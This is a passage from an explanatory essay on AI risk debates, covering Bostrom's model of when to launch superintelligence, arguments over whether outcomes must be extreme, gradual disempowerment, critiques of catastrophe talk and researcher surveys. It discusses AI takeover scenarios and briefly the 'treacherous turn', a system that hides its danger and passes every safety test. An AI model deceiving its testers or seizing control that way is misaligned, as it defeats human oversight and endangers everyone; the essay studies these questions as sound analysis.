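Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In his simplest model, if the risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r, the best waiting time is

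t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate, set at 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the answer is to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
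| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, waiting longest is best when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if research achieves almost nothing and soon unnecessary if it works very quickly. Even then, the best time to launch comes while the danger is still great. If the chance of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is still about 19% at that time.

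The model's death rate also makes waiting look more harmful than it is. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, while 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The rates differ because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. With the actual rate, the wait in the previous example rises from 9 years to about 20. The true figure is probably between the two, since the population ages during the wait.

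A more detailed version of the model divides the time before launch into two phases. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, Bostrom expects a burst of progress on safety, a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could backfire by pushing the work into secret or military projects, or by becoming a permanent ban.

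Others want to slow down much sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay of that length can make sense even under Bostrom's formula if the starting risk is high and safety research progresses slowly but steadily.

The mathematician Olle Häggström read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing ahead, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper disclaims any particular policy, but it does count only the interests of people who already exist. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. Another reply, to a critic who thought it unfit as a basis for society's decisions, was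 that governments usually take an even narrower view, giving little weight to future generations or to people in other countries.

### What changed after 2014

Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper a striking evolution from the caution of *Superintelligence*. Part of that change is a return to the view in the 2003 paper, which recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers such as advanced weapons. *Superintelligence* (2014) also said that a good outcome would almost certainly let people alive at the time live indefinitely.

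The largest change in Bostrom's argument is in whose interests he counts. If all possible future generations matter, a long delay is worth accepting for even a slight reduction in the risk of losing everything. But someone who is 70 today would probably die during that delay. Bostrom could therefore recommend caution in 2014 and speed in 2026 without changing his estimate of the danger.

Bostrom now says that misaligned superintelligence might well leave some or all people alive, which makes building it a better gamble for them. This is compatible with his 2014 argument, because people could survive and humanity could still lose most of its future. The treacherous turn is harder to reconcile with the new paper's treatment of safety tests, because the system he described in 2014 would pass every test. In the new paper, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so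 more dangerous systems fail more often.

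## Whether the outcome must be extreme

Many people who expect superintelligence think the future will be either extremely good or extremely bad, with little chance of anything in between. They seldom spell out why, but the argument needs three premises:

1. A superintelligence, or whoever controls it, would have enough power to settle the long-term future.
2. Nobody could later undo what it had settled.
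3. Small differences in its goals would lead to very different worlds.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "all or nothing" view. In their version, the outcome depends entirely on alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the goals people intend. If developers fail, humanity loses control for good, and if they succeed, people use the AI to solve all their other problems. In *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect the first outcome. They think a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction.

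The three premises allow for many different futures. To get only two, one has to add that nearly every imperfect goal ends in disaster.

### Goals that are partly right

Yudkowsky has defended that addition with the example of a mind that has every human value except a dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever, so one missing value would ruin the whole future.

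The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a more general reason. A system's objective usually covers only some of the things the system can change, and the system will often push the others to extreme values. One of those may be something people care about. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 54% of the researchers asked about this argument thought it pointed to a very important problem or to one of the most important in the field.

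Whether a partly right goal ends this badly depends on its mathematical form. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of resources between a project of its own, x, and people, y:

| What the machine maximizes | Units that people get |
|---|---|
| x | 0 |
| 0.99x + 0.01y | 0 |
| 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln y | 1 |

The second goal gives people some weight but leaves them with nothing, because every unit advances the goal more when the machine uses it for the project. Under the third goal, each extra unit counts for less than the one before, so the machine gives people a share equal to their weight. If the total were the resources of the solar system, 1% could support everyone alive in great comfort. Nobody writes formulas like these into today's models, and nobody knows which one a much more capable model's preferences would resemble.

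Even the 1% future is hard to classify. It might be close to utopia for people alive at the time, but it could also be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity would have permanently lost most of its potential. Part of the gap between the two extremes therefore comes from measuring outcomes against everything humanity might have had.

### One power or several

If a single system controls everything and has an even chance of having good goals, the outcome will be either entirely good or entirely bad. If ten systems each control a tenth, and each independently has the same even chance, the outcome is almost certain to be mixed, because the chance that all ten turn out alike is about 1 in 500. The expected share controlled by systems with good goals is half in both cases.

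AI systems probably would not turn out good or bad independently of one another, since developers train their models with similar methods on similar data. Even if some turned out good and others bad, that mix would last only if the bad systems could not overpower the good ones.

Slow change weakens the second premise. In a takeoff lasting years, like the one Christiano expected, people could see weaker systems fail and correct the problem before anything became permanent. The first premise may also assume too much. Genewein and colleagues caution that even AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure aging, upload minds or restore the climate. Such physical and practical limits would make both utopia and total domination harder to reach.

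### Decades of ordinary change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind all three premises. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that utopian and dystopian visions both mistakenly treat AI as something like a separate species. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor.

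Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on its speed, so a breakthrough in a laboratory may take decades to transform work. Over that time, controlling AI would become a growing part of people's jobs. They do not claim that progress would then stop, but they think predicting what follows would be as futile as predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

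They present this as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A person could share that median and still give catastrophe a 20% chance, so their position leaves more room for the extremes than the essay's tone suggests. Their policy argument still applies. They recommend resilience, and warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

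Economic growth has so far stayed at ordinary rates, which fits their account. But slow adoption of AI in hospitals doesn't slow an AI company that uses its own model for research. In a later note about a chart of research automation at Anthropic, Narayanan compares this case to software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have reached that point, and he finds that they release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He expects AI to take over any research task that someone can specify, while people keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalize.

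Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He thinks the danger is a closed loop in which AI improves AI without people, and that regulators should target that loop instead of superintelligence or the amount of computing used in training. On this point he is close to the people he disagrees with. His forecast also depends on companies leaving the bottleneck in place, and a company in a close race has a strong reason to remove it.

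### A century in ten years

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid change, but they still deny that only two outcomes are possible. They think AI that could replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They discuss ten kinds of challenge that could follow, including new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital minds, claims to resources in space, a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, and a category for challenges nobody has thought of yet.

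If the world faced ten independent challenges and had a 90% chance of handling each one well, it would handle all ten well only 35% of the time and fail at one or two 58% of the time. The usual result would be a world good in most respects and seriously wrong in some. The real challenges differ, though, in how much else a failure would affect. A badly run settlement of space would leave much else intact, while a permanent dictatorship would affect everything.

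MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about the pace of technological change, because institutions would not speed up as technology did. They compare the situation to a normal century in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A legislature that takes five years to repair a bad law would still take five years, but in that time technology would have made fifty years of normal progress. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile negotiations, thought that if the American government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "filled with far more risks".

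An aligned superintelligence could help with some of this, but new weapons might come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion, and a country that had already won the race would have much less reason to sign one.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research also rejects the choice between salvation and destruction, but for a different reason. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports his view that superintelligence is collective and has existed for thousands of years, and that systems become dangerous and unproductive when their designers separate AI from people. Evans and colleagues also see intelligence as social. Even if society is already a superintelligence, it is unclear what will happen once machines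 do most of its thinking, and whether it would still need people.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the outcome might not have to be extreme. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. As AI fills these roles, each institution loses a reason to serve people's interests. These losses can reinforce one another, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law. No machine has to seize power or deceive anyone, and each step could look sensible at the time. In the end, people might lack the means to reverse these changes.

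This would be a catastrophe reached slowly, with power spread among many systems. A gradual takeoff and a close race between companies both count against Bostrom's scenario, but they would not be enough to prevent this one. Having time to correct mistakes helps only while the people who want to correct them still have some leverage. People start with all the votes and nearly all the property, and they could use both to secure a share of what machines produce. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think this protection could erode, but they don't show that it will.

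### Danger without an explosion

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith objects that too much of the debate about AI safety is about recursive self-improvement and whether to slow development to prevent it. He argues that very capable AI is dangerous with or without an intelligence explosion.

The danger Smith ranks first is biological. *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) starts from the idea that the human body, like software, has weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Natural diseases kill as a side effect of spreading, but a person with a capable AI might design one to kill, and Smith thinks many people would try. The AI would have to be very good at biology and either willing to help or tricked into helping. It would not need goals of its own or a lead over its rivals. Two months earlier, Naam had argued that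 AI's feedback loop was several times too weak to sustain an intelligence explosion, which suggests that the worry does not depend on expecting one.

If Smith is right, utopia and catastrophe have different requirements. Ending aging and poverty would take decades of discoveries and a great deal of building, perhaps with the help of a superintelligence, whereas a small group might need to succeed only once to kill a large part of humanity. If AI levelled off somewhat above human ability, utopia could then be out of reach while the risk of catastrophe remained.

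### How researchers divided their probability

Two surveys described earlier also asked how good or bad human-level AI would be for humanity in the long run. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. If they accepted the argument that only two outcomes are possible, they should have put most of the probability on the two extremes, where an even split would put 40%. The table gives the average answers from Müller and Bostrom for 2012 and 2013, and from AI Impacts for 2023. The last column gives each group's median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI.

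| Group | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad | Both extremes | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 35% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 52% | 90% |
| Greek Association for AI | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 37% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 28% | 50% |
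| All four groups | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% | 42% | 75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% | 32% | 60% |

Only attendees of the AGI conferences put more than half of their probability on extreme outcomes. The most-cited authors and the researchers surveyed in 2023 put less on them than an even split across the possible outcomes would.

AI Impacts concluded from a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues that few AI researchers are confident optimists or pessimists, rather than the field being split between people sure of utopia and people sure of ruin. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. One in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely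 bad outcome at 25% or more.

Doubt about superintelligence explains only part of this result. Defenders of the all-or-nothing view could answer that the question was about human-level AI, and that people who doubt superintelligence will naturally choose the middle. But if every superintelligence led to an extreme outcome, the figures for extreme outcomes in the last two columns should be about equal to those for superintelligence, or higher, since "in the long run" covers more than thirty years. In every group, the figure for extreme outcomes was only between a half and two thirds of the figure for superintelligence. The comparison is rough, because it compares averages with medians and some of the 2023 respondents answered only one of the two questions. Still, it suggests that many researchers think superintelligence is compatible with a fairly ordinary future.

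The exact percentages deserve little trust, because they vary with the wording of the question and the choice of respondents. When Grace and colleagues asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the average was 16%, compared with 9% for the whole "extremely bad" category. A third group, asked only about such disasters caused by people's inability to *control* AI, gave 19%, although that is a narrower event. According to Epoch AI, three quarters of the forecasters who predicted AI's progress in 2025, whom it describes as resembling junior AI professionals in the AI safety community, gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In the 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave such outcomes a chance of 10% or more.

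### Who gains from talk of extremes

Some critics focus mainly on who benefits from these forecasts. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan argues that warnings of catastrophe give power to the companies that issue them. A company that says its product could end the world can present itself as the one responsible builder, attract enormous investment and make routine regulation look trivial. Governments then create taskforces for hypothetical systems while algorithms already dictate the movements of warehouse workers. O'Sullivan also finds the usual forecast of five to twenty years convenient, because it is near enough to justify spending now and far enough to postpone accountability.

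In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they connect with twentieth-century eugenics. They see the hope of utopia and the fear of extinction as products of the same ideology. Separately from this history, they argue that developers should build narrower tools, because engineers test a system for safety against a defined purpose, which a system meant to do everything lacks.

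The usual reply is that a person's motive for making a claim does not determine whether the claim is true. A company that sells flood barriers profits from warnings about floods, but those warnings can still be correct. Good and Vinge also made the argument decades before any company could raise money with it.

There is also some evidence about motives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes the resignation in September of Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that the fear inside them was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tend to tone it down in public. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who remained at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This counters the charge of cynicism but not all of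 O'Sullivan's case, because a sincere belief can be wrong and can still be good for business.

Two of O'Sullivan's factual claims are less well supported. He writes that the predicted date for human-level AI keeps getting later. That was true of the early predictions, but researchers have since moved their dates closer, and many recent forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. He also suggests that attention to extinction leads people to neglect present harms. That may well be true of governments, but it isn't true of researchers as a group. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality.

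O'Sullivan grants that theorists of superintelligence clarified questions about control and long-term risk. His criticism is most useful as a reason to check the companies' evidence. For example, Anthropic can benefit from a finding that its AI is speeding up its own research, and the company redacted much of the material behind METR's version of that finding.

### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams describes himself as a skeptic about imminent superintelligence, but he does not think anyone can dismiss the people who predict it as charlatans. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he splits their view into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterward. Each prediction combines a claim about the direction of change with a claim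 about its speed and scale.

Williams thinks the best objections concern only the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. Self-improvement could be slower than its advocates expect, superintelligence could be more uneven and less powerful, and society could change more gradually. He finds none of these objections decisive, so he thinks skeptics have to accept that the forecasters may be entirely right and that societies should take this possibility into account when they make decisions.

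His evidence on direction is strong. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, about twice as fast as the average since 2019.

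The argument for two outcomes, however, depends mostly on speed and scale. One system can determine the future only if its advantage is very large, and people lose the chance to correct it only if events move too fast for them to respond or they lose their leverage. If Williams is right to doubt the forecasters on these points, mixed outcomes become more likely, though gradual disempowerment remains possible even if AI advances slowly. His evidence also concerns what AI can do, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not help predict whether one company will get far ahead or how a government would treat citizens whose work it no longer needed.
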